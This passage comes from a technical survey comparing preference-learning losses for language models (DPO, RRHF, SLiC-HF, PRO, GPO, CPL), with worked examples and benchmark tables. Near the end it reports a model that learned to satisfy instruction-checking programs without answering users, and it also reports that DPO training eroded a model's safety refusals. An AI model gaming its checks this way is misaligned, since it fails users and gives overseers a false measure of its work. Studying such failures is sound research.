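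In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, this advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the Bradley-Terry formula, with no reward function, Q-function or value function left to learn. The contribution statement credits Rafailov with proposing this link. For a preferred clip $\sigma^+$ and a rejected clip $\sigma^-$, the loss is

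$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda\, \alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

where the $\sigma$ before the large bracket is the logistic function. Hejna and colleagues adapted the factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, from An and colleagues' contrastive method. It addresses the weakness that had led Liu and colleagues to add cross-entropy to BRIO, which is that a loss based only on differences lets both examples become improbable. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and ignore discounting. With $\lambda = 1$, two clips with log-likelihoods of −10 each have a loss of 0.69, and so do two clips with −50 each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 0.97 and 2.58, so training favors keeping the recorded actions probable.

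Adding a reference policy turns the advantage into $\alpha \log(\pi^*/\mu)$, which has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip contains one action and both clips start from the same state. Reward and regret then differ only by $V$, which is the same for both responses, so DPO's loss is the same whether people judge reward or regret.

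The team tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The main baseline learned a reward and then used Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), in the version Hejna and Sadigh had tuned for the IPL paper. When the data contained every possible comparison among 2,500 clips, CPL succeeded in 66.6% of attempts on average, compared with 56.2% for the IQL baseline and 51.3% for SFT on the preferred clips. With 10,000 comparisons spread over 20,000 clips, CPL's lead over the IQL baseline shrank to about five percentage points. When the policies received camera images instead of exact positions, the lead was three points with dense comparisons and half a point with sparse ones. CPL trained 1.6 times faster than the IQL baseline on images and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

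These preferences came from a nearly perfect policy rather than from people. The policy labeled the clips by estimated regret, so the data fitted CPL's assumption by design. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should also help the rival method, because an advantage makes a very informative reward. The experiments don't show how well CPL would do with human choices, which may not exactly follow either reward or regret.

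## The four losses compared on one example

For a pair of responses, all four ranking losses have the form $f(m)$, where $m = s_w - s_l$. The model gives the preferred response a score $s_w$ and the other a score $s_l$, and $f$ falls as $m$ grows. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) presents RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO in the same notation, and PRO also fits this form. In the table, $\ell$ is a response's log-likelihood, $n$ is its number of tokens and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is its log-likelihood under the reference model. The table omits PRO's temperature.

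| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | $\ell / n$ | $\ell$ | $\beta(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})$ | $\ell / n$ |
| Length-normalized | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reference model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Loss $f(m)$ | $\max(0, -m)$ | $\max(0, \delta - m)$ | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ |
| Shape | Hinge, no margin | Hinge with margin | Logistic | Logistic |
| Compares | Every pair in a list | One pair | One pair; list version in the appendix | A whole list |
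| Added SFT term | Best response, weight 1 | Target text, weight $\lambda$ | None | Best response, weight 0.05 for a pair |

Song and colleagues raised PRO's SFT weight with the length of the ranking, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.8 for five.

### Two answers about a kettle

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and people prefer a 20-token answer to a 10-token one. The starting model, which is also the reference model, gives the longer answer a log-likelihood of −24 and the shorter one −10. Training changes these to −20 and −16. The table gives the ranking loss without any SFT term.

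| | Start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer: sum (average per token) | −24 (−1.2) | −20 (−1.0) |
| Other answer: sum (average per token) | −10 (−1.0) | −16 (−1.6) |
| RRHF | 0.2 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF, margin 1 | 15 | 5 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| PRO | 0.798 | 0.437 |

RRHF compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. The preferred answer starts 0.2 behind and ends 0.6 ahead. Because RRHF has no margin, its ranking loss falls to zero as soon as the averages are equal and stays there as the lead grows. PRO compares the same averages, but its logistic loss would keep falling if the lead grew beyond 0.6.

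SLiC-HF compares summed log-probabilities, so the longer answer is still 4 behind after training, although its average is better. The loss also requires a lead of 1, so it equals 5. If the shorter answer stayed at −16, the longer one would have to reach −15, an average of −0.75 per token, for the loss to be zero. Meng and colleagues warn that training on sums inflates the probabilities of long texts in this way.

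DPO's loss depends only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed since the start of training, so the original gap of 14 has no effect. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the other has lost 6, which gives the preferred answer a lead of 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.

Reversing the preference makes the role of length clearer. If people had preferred the short answer, RRHF and SLiC-HF would both have started with a ranking loss of zero. PRO's loss would have started at 0.598, and DPO's would still have started at 0.693, because DPO gives both answers in every pair the same implicit reward before training.

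Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood therefore removes much but not all of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood in trained models. The correlation was 0.82 for a version of SimPO that scores responses by summed log-likelihood, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which uses the average.

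DPO's implicit rewards can also be in the right order while the preferred answer still has the lower average log-likelihood. If training had moved the total log-likelihoods only to −23 and −10.5, the implicit rewards would be in the right order, but the averages, −1.15 and −1.05, would still be in the wrong order. Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ordered correctly. They consider it a flaw because methods for generating text roughly follow average log-likelihood. But RLHF's optimum can also leave a preferred response less probable than its rival, as in the basil example, so a mismatch doesn't show that DPO has failed to optimize its objective.

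### How hard each loss pushes

Each ranking loss pushes the preferred answer's log-likelihood up and the other's down. The table shows the strength of each push, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that log-likelihood.

| | Start: up | Start: down | After training: up | After training: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
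| PRO | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

Changing the learning rate can offset an overall difference in size, so SLiC-HF's larger numbers don't necessarily mean faster training. The important differences are how the pushes change and how they are divided between the two answers. The hinge losses stop pushing as soon as the pair meets its target, while the logistic losses push gradually less. RRHF and PRO push twice as hard on the shorter answer as on the longer one because they divide by length. For a 10-token answer, this division has the same effect as setting DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1.

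The SFT terms add to the upward push. As Yuan and colleagues write RRHF's loss, its SFT term pushes the preferred answer up with a strength of 1, 20 times the ranking term's push, and continues after the ranking loss reaches zero. *3D-Properties*, a 2024 analysis of DPO and related losses, shows the same pattern for SLiC when the SFT target is the preferred response. The upward push on the log-likelihoods is $1 + \lambda$ and the downward push is 1 until the pair meets the margin, when they become $\lambda$ and 0. PRO's SFT term adds 0.05, nearly twice its ranking term's initial upward push.

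An upward push doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable. Both answers depend on the same parameters, so an update meant for one also moves the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of a small training step:

$$\Delta \ell_w \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - d_l\, g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \ell_l \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\, g_w \cdot g_l - d_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

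Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the upward and downward pushes, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same parameter change would raise both log-likelihoods.

Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, and their dot product is 5. With two equal pushes of 1, as in DPO or SLiC-HF's ranking term, the changes are proportional to −1 and −4. Both answers become less probable, although the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the other. Raising the upward push to 1.5 changes the results to +1 and −1.5, as a developer would want. At 2, they are +3 and +1, so the rejected answer becomes more probable too. An SFT term can therefore keep the preferred answer from becoming less probable, but a heavily weighted one can also make the rejected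 answer more probable.

The two gradients tend to align when the responses share words. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", training raised the probability of the correct one. When the same words followed the label in both responses, training lowered the probability of the correct response, and lowered it further when the shared ending was longer. The model learned to prefer the correct label but assigned less probability to the words that followed.

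On Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the log-likelihoods of both summaries in a pair, while RRHF and SLiC-HF raised the log-likelihood of the preferred one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT term. They didn't test PRO, but its SFT term should work in the same direction. In the kettle example, PRO's SFT term raises the ratio of the upward push to the downward push from 0.5 to 1.4.

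### Generalized Preference Optimization

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, proposed a single formula for a family of preference losses, which they call GPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = f(\beta \rho), \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Reward modeling can be treated as a classification problem, in which the difference between two rewards predicts which response a person preferred. Any suitable classification loss can train the reward model, and DPO's substitution turns that loss into a loss on the policy. The logistic loss gives DPO, a squared loss gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization, a 2023 variant of DPO), and the hinge loss reportedly gives SLiC.

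They also proved that DPO's equivalence with RLHF doesn't depend on the logistic function. For any $f$ in the family, the best possible policy is also the RLHF optimum for a reward model trained with the same $f$.

The hinge in GPO is $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)$, which uses the reference model, unlike the hinge in SLiC-HF. Tang and colleagues say that they leave out SLiC's supervised term, but they don't mention this difference. In the kettle example, with $\beta = 0.1$, GPO's hinge falls from 1 to 0, while SLiC-HF's loss falls from 15 to 5.

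Rewriting SLiC-HF's loss in terms of $\rho$ shows where the two part ways:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - (\ell_w - \ell_l)\big) = \max\big(0,\; \delta + (\ell_{\text{ref},l} - \ell_{\text{ref},w}) - \rho\big)$$

GPO's hinge requires the same change for every pair, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. The change SLiC-HF requires depends on which answer started ahead and by how much. For the kettle answers, it is 1 + 14 = 15. If people had preferred the short answer, it would have been 1 − 14 = −13, so the loss would have stayed at zero even if the preferred answer lost up to 13 relative to the other.

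*Cal-DPO* (2024) also gives the hinge in GPO's form, and *AMaPO* (2025) says SLiC can be interpreted as a hinge-loss variant of DPO. *3D-Properties* and Meng and colleagues use the original loss, so a published "SLiC" result may be for either one.

GPO doesn't cover RRHF or PRO either, since both score responses by average token log-probability and use no reference model. Adding a reference model to RRHF would stop its ranking loss from working, because every pair would start with $\rho = 0$, where a hinge without a margin is already zero and provides no gradient. RRHF can do without a margin only because it compares the model's actual likelihoods, which may start in the wrong order.

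Of the four losses, then, GPO fully covers only DPO. It explains how DPO limits drift without a separate penalty. Near the start of training, DPO's loss is approximately

$$0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{8}(\beta\rho)^2$$

The middle term rewards a larger lead for the preferred response, and the last penalizes any change in the gap between the two responses. For the trained kettle answers, the approximation gives 0.318, close to the exact 0.313. Tang and colleagues note that this penalty applies to the responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF's KL penalty applies to the responses the model currently generates. The two penalties rise together while the model stays close to the reference model, but the connection weakens as the model moves away.

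The shape of $f$ matters most when people always make the same choice. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability, and the data always rank them in the same order. DPO keeps raising the probability of the best one toward 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. GPO's hinge with $\beta = 1$ stops once each response's log-likelihood is 1 higher than the next's, which gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. *SLIME* (2026) describes DPO's behavior in such cases as ignoring the KL constraint.

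Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never this consistent, and they found little difference between the losses in their experiments. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts with six choices of $f$ and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six showed a similar trade-off between quality and distance from the reference model, though the best $\beta$ was about 1 for some and 10 for others. The hinge loss in these tests used the reference model, so the results don't apply directly to SLiC-HF.

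### What each loss settles on

The four ranking losses would give different models even if training reached the exact minimum of each. The table shows this for the kettle answers when many people compare them and don't all agree. It gives the gap between the preferred answer and the other at each loss's minimum, depending on how many people prefer the longer one, and leaves out the SFT terms.

| Loss | Gap measured in | 60% prefer it | 73% prefer it | 95% prefer it |
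|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF, margin 1 | Log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Log-likelihood | −10 | −4 | 15 |
| PRO | Average log-likelihood | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The size of the majority doesn't affect which lead minimizes the hinge losses. With 73% in favor, increasing the longer answer's lead under SLiC-HF lowers the loss on 73 comparisons in every 100 and raises it on the other 27, so the total loss falls until the lead reaches the margin. Beyond that point, the loss on the 73 is already zero, while the loss on the 27 keeps growing. RRHF has no margin, so its loss is lowest when the two answers tie. This matters less in RRHF's main experiments, where a reward model ranked the responses and so never gave conflicting labels for the same pair.

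With the logistic losses, PRO and DPO, the best gap between the two answers also depends on the size of the majority. PRO's loss is lowest when the gap in average log-probability equals the log-odds of people's choices. DPO's loss is lowest when the gap in total log-probability equals the reference model's gap of −14 plus ten times the log-odds. If 73% of people prefer the longer answer, the log-odds are about 1, so DPO would stop at a gap of −4, the same as after training in the example. The shorter answer would then still be about 55 times as probable as the longer one.

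The score matters as much as the shape of the loss. Nothing in the ranking loss of PRO or SLiC-HF keeps the model near its starting point. SLiC-HF's score is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every possible response the same probability. Dividing the score by length also changes the target, because two responses with the same average log-probability per token can have different total probabilities.

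Adding an SFT term changes the optimum too, because the term rewards increasing the absolute probability of the preferred or target text. If the term used the winner of each comparison as its target, a model would minimize that term alone by writing the longer answer 73% of the time, the shorter one 27% of the time, and never anything else.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, used an algorithm to check 33 preference-learning objectives for equivalence. The check didn't include PRO, but it also classed RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO as three different objectives. This adds only modest support, because the method assumes a strictly monotone loss function, while a hinge loss becomes flat once a pair meets the margin.

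Some differences between the papers are only in notation. For a pair of responses, PRO's fraction of exponentials is DPO's logistic function written another way, and GPO's hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ is a hinge with a margin of 10, multiplied by 0.1. For three or more responses, DPO's pairwise and list versions have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, but otherwise their optima can differ.

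## Mid-2023 to 2026: how the four objectives fared

In September 2023, less than four months after DPO appeared, the six-person SLiC-HF team and one new colleague published a paper that put the SLiC-HF and DPO losses into a common framework. Most later work on RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO also used DPO as its point of comparison.

### SLiC-HF and DPO as two classifiers

Liu and colleagues treated preference learning as a classification problem. In these terms DPO is logistic regression. SLiC-HF is almost a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to separate two classes by a margin. The match isn't exact, because SLiC-HF also has an SFT term and uses a tournament to rank its samples. Unlike DPO, SLiC-HF has no reference model in its scores, so the team added a third loss, a hinge on DPO's log-ratios:

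$$\max(0,\; 1 - \gamma\rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the other response's. Generalized Preference Optimization later presented this hinge loss as SLiC, so the confusion over the name may have started here.

Their main objection to DPO was that the compared responses should come from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in order to estimate it well, whereas DPO had trained on people's comparisons of text from other models. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training, so their method, RSO, approximates it using a separate reward model, which DPO had removed. The SFT model generates 64 responses, and rejection sampling keeps eight of them. It accepts a response with probability $e^{-d/\beta}$, where $d$ is how far the response's reward falls below that of the best remaining one. At their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, a response 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance of being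 accepted, and one 1.5 below has a 5% chance. A ranking model then labels pairs drawn from these eight.

The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained T5-Large model's text to the Reddit user's summary or, for dialogue, to the preferred reply in the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Loss | Reddit: human comparisons | Reddit: SFT samples | Reddit: rejection samples | Dialogue: human comparisons | Dialogue: SFT samples | Dialogue: rejection samples |
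|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF's hinge | 60.54 | 67.34 | 69.26 | 15.69 | 30.66 | 32.56 |
| Hinge with reference model | 66.63 | 68.46 | 70.84 | 22.89 | 35.96 | 38.58 |
| DPO's logistic loss | 67.72 | 69.02 | 71.86 | 24.01 | 39.56 | 40.98 |

On human comparisons, adding the reference model to the hinge loss gained 6 to 7 points, while replacing the hinge with DPO's logistic curve gained only about one more. DPO's advantage over SLiC-HF on this data therefore came mostly from the reference model. The source of the pairs mattered even more for dialogue, where using labeled samples from the SFT model improved the result for DPO's loss by more than 15 points. In a model with 11 billion parameters, rejection samples still raised that result from 52.80% to 70.26% on dialogue, but only from 85.03% to 86.01% on Reddit posts.

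Human raters also preferred the models trained on rejection samples. Among the three models trained with DPO's loss, they chose the summary from the rejection-sample model for 48% of Reddit posts, from the model trained on human comparisons for 21%, and from the model trained on SFT samples for 10%. PaLM 2-L had ranked the SFT-sample model above the human-comparison one. The raters found no clear difference between models trained with the logistic loss and those trained with the hinge loss that uses a reference model. They didn't judge models trained with SLiC-HF's original hinge loss.

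### Comparisons on the same models

The SimPO paper has the broadest comparison of RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned each method's hyperparameters and reported its best result in each of four setups. In the two "base" setups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the two "instruct" setups, they started with a model its developer had already trained to follow instructions. That model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst as the training pair.

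Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Method | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| RRHF | 11.6 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 26.9 / 26.2 |
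| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

In every setup, DPO scored between 1.5 and 9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the better of RRHF and SLiC-HF. On Arena-Hard, it scored lower than both with the instruction-trained Mistral model. Scores on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, hardly differed between the methods, and Meng and colleagues thought that small differences on it might be random.

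The SimPO researchers had an interest in making SimPO look good, but no obvious reason to favor DPO over RRHF or SLiC-HF. Their comparison does handicap RRHF in one respect, because every method trained on a single pair of responses per prompt. RRHF was therefore not tested with the longer lists it was designed for, even in the setups where five responses were available.

PRO isn't in the table, but one of the paper's other tests comes close to it. SimPO compares average log-probabilities with a logistic loss and adds a margin. Without the margin, its loss is

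$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(p_w - p_l)\big)$$

which is PRO's ranking loss for a pair, with a constant $\beta$ in place of the gap between two reward-model scores. This version scored 16.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the base Mistral model and 30.9% with the instruct model, ahead of DPO in both cases. It isn't PRO, since it has no SFT term and starts from a fine-tuned model. But the result suggests that PRO's score and loss shape could compete with DPO's when well tuned.

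In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested PRO. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless data, scored its replies with a reward model not used in training, and had GPT-4 compare them with two sets of alternatives. "Iterative DPO" means DPO on the model's own new responses, labeled by a reward model. The last two columns give the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

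| Method | Average reward | Net wins against the dataset's preferred replies | Net wins against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | −11 | −5 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 0 | +1 |
| DPO | 0.611 | +31 | +37 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | +28 | +41 |
| PPO | 0.718 | +35 | +45 |

The SFT model scored 0.532, so RRHF and PRO apparently did not improve on it. That is hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' results, in which RRHF improved on the starting model in all four setups. Xu and colleagues wrote that they were interested in DPO and PPO, and they may have spent less effort on RRHF and PRO. Their table is good evidence that DPO was easier to get working, but weaker evidence about what RRHF and PRO can do.

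Later papers still used the older methods as baselines. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), for example, compared its method with RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO. By then DPO also had many variants competing with it.

### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had underrated PPO, and they traced the problem to three implementation details: normalizing the advantages within each batch, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen.

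These details mattered most for writing programs. One test used introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the problems after SFT, but only 18.0% after PPO with a batch size of 64. With normalized advantages it recovered to 38.1%, with larger batches it reached 42.3%, and with the moving reference model it reached 44.4%.

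On dialogue, however, even the unimproved PPO had a reward score of 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 also rated PPO's replies better than DPO's, by 42 to 30 with 28 ties. If those are counts from 100 comparisons, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so this result is less convincing than the reward scores.

DPO did worst on CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%. Bad labels can't explain this, because test cases determined which programs were correct. Xu and colleagues didn't try RRHF, SLiC-HF or PRO on code. Those methods also learn from a fixed set of responses, but their SFT terms would at least have kept raising the probability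 of a correct program.

Xu and colleagues blamed the fact that DPO can favor responses missing from the comparisons, as in the basil example. They proved that every policy PPO can reach minimizes DPO's loss, but so do some policies that PPO would never produce. In their counterexample, the reference model gives one response zero probability. DPO's theorem excludes that case, and language models never give a response exactly zero probability. A small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses shows a milder form of the problem, in which DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the comparisons.

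Better data fixed part of the problem. On a dataset of safety preferences, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. The figure rose to 71.8% when the starting model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses, and to 99.9% after four rounds of iterative DPO, compared with 99.5% for PPO. PPO's answers were still much more helpful. Iterative DPO also needs a reward model to label the data in each round, so it loses one of DPO's main advantages.

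Other comparisons found a smaller gap. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained both methods on the same preference data and found that PPO scored higher by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. In theoretical work, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which RLHF produces a better policy than DPO and another in which DPO produces the better one, under the same assumption about how flexible the reward model and the policy are.

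These results undermine the original DPO paper's suggestion that a simpler method need not reduce quality. PPO usually did better when the team knew how to run it well.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less probable, and asked where the lost probability goes.

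The problem appeared even in the simplest case, with one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Training the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

This happens because a model chooses a token by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token, and a closer match means a higher probability. DPO's update moves the internal vector in the direction that separates the preferred token from the rejected one. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the stored numbers represent how affirmative a word is, with −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the update raises the internal number. Raising it by 1 changes the three scores by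 −2, −3 and +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both.

This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

For longer responses, they measured the risk with a similarity score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

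$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding an SFT term to DPO.

*From r to Q* (2024) offers a partial defense of DPO, pointing out that developers usually fine-tune on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average implicit reward is

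$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Any movement away from the reference model therefore lowers this average, so training at all causes some decline. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. But according to the paper, DPO then shifts probability toward responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting. The algebra explains why preferred responses lose probability, but it doesn't make that loss any safer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) still reported dramatic drops in probability for both preferred and rejected responses on test data.

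The problem extends beyond DPO. Razin and colleagues analyzed losses that depend on the difference between two log-likelihoods, and they name SLiC's as one. They extended the analysis to losses that weight the two log-likelihoods differently or include an SFT term, a description that fits RRHF and PRO. The SFT term gives SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO some protection. The Reddit experiments by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggested this for RRHF and SLiC-HF, but the refusal experiment shows that the protection has limits.

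### Pairs left in the wrong order

A related criticism is that models trained on preferences often still give the rejected response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that four public models gave the preferred response at least as high a probability in 53% to 54% of pairs using average log-probabilities, barely better than guessing, and in 40% to 42% using summed log-probabilities. The problem wasn't specific to DPO, since two of the models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, were trained with DPO and the other two, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, with RLHF.

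In theory, perfect training would typically have led the two DPO models to rank 97% to 99% of the pairs correctly, much better than they did. In practice, training stops far from that optimum. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time its loss on new data reached its minimum. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

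The reference model makes some pairs very hard to correct. If it gives the rejected response a log-likelihood that is $c$ higher than the preferred response's, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the kettle example, $c$ is 14. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.220, but the trained model had reached only 0.313. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss would have to fall to 0.0009.

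RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO don't face this obstacle, because their ranking terms contain no reference model. Yet RRHF and SLiC-HF mostly lost to DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests, which suggests that ranking responses correctly isn't enough to produce good text. The ranking study offers a likely reason. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell. The researchers suggest that pushing the ranking too hard damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and their finding is better read as a description of what DPO does than as proof that it fails.

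### Whole rankings in 2026

PRO's central idea, that a loss should use a whole ranking, still interested only a minority of researchers in October 2026. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) described ranked training as considerably less explored than training on pairs in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*.

Their own loss, like PRO's, works down a ranking and compares each response with those below it, but it uses fixed weights. For five responses, the comparisons starting from first, second, third and fourth place have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Within the first comparison, the second- to fifth-ranked responses have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so the worst response counts four times as much as the second-best. PRO's temperature had a similar purpose but required reward-model scores.

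Haldar and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, trained on pairs, with its Plackett-Luce version, trained on rankings of five responses. They measured how closely each model's average log-probabilities followed the target ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Using full rankings raised the score from 0.100 to 0.113 on one model, from 0.042 to 0.047 on a second and from 0.448 to 0.453 on a third. These gains are small and may be partly due to the setup. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but five responses make ten pairs, so the pairwise version may have covered fewer prompts.

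The new loss did better. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval's questions, against the same model before preference training. Mallows-RCPO is Tang and Feng's method based on the Mallows model.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 56.50 | 48.57 | 51.30 | 68.91 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.80 | 50.80 | 61.73 | 83.16 |
| New loss, total-variation version | 81.24 | 55.27 | 65.84 | 94.84 |

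The Plackett-Luce loss came last each time, and training the Llama 8B model with it brought no improvement. Longer rankings also helped in this study, whereas earlier work had found little benefit from ordering the lower places. This is possibly because Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores. That would remove much of the noise that Tang and Feng had blamed for the weak results of full rankings.

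The Plackett-Luce version of DPO comes from the appendix of the DPO paper, although Haldar and colleagues credit it to Song and colleagues, whose own method, PRO, uses no reference model. PRO's way of handling a ranking is still used, but mostly in combination with DPO's score.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning

Several model developers reported using DPO. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024 and added an SFT term on the preferred responses, partly to keep the probability of those responses from falling. Alibaba's Qwen team followed DPO with online reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 used a length-normalized form of DPO and then reinforcement learning. None of the three trained with RRHF, SLiC-HF or PRO, although those methods already had features like Meta's SFT term and Tülu 3's length normalization, which the original DPO lacked.

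The reinforcement learning in such recipes has changed since 2023. Many teams now use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks an answer, such as tests for code. They often use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Verifiable rewards also make the reward model unnecessary, which leaves one network in training and one frozen reference model. Together these take 20 bytes per parameter by the earlier count, the same as for DPO. DPO has therefore lost much of the memory advantage over reinforcement learning that it had when the alternative was PPO, though reinforcement learning still has to generate text throughout training.

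*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team that made this switch while building a language model for corporate use. The team tried DPO to make the model follow precise instructions, but DPO brought no improvement and made responses about 1.5 times as long. They then moved to GRPO-style training with programs that checked whether responses followed each instruction. Measured accuracy rose quickly, but the model also learned to satisfy the programs without answering the user's question. In one case, it wrote only the initials that the instruction required.

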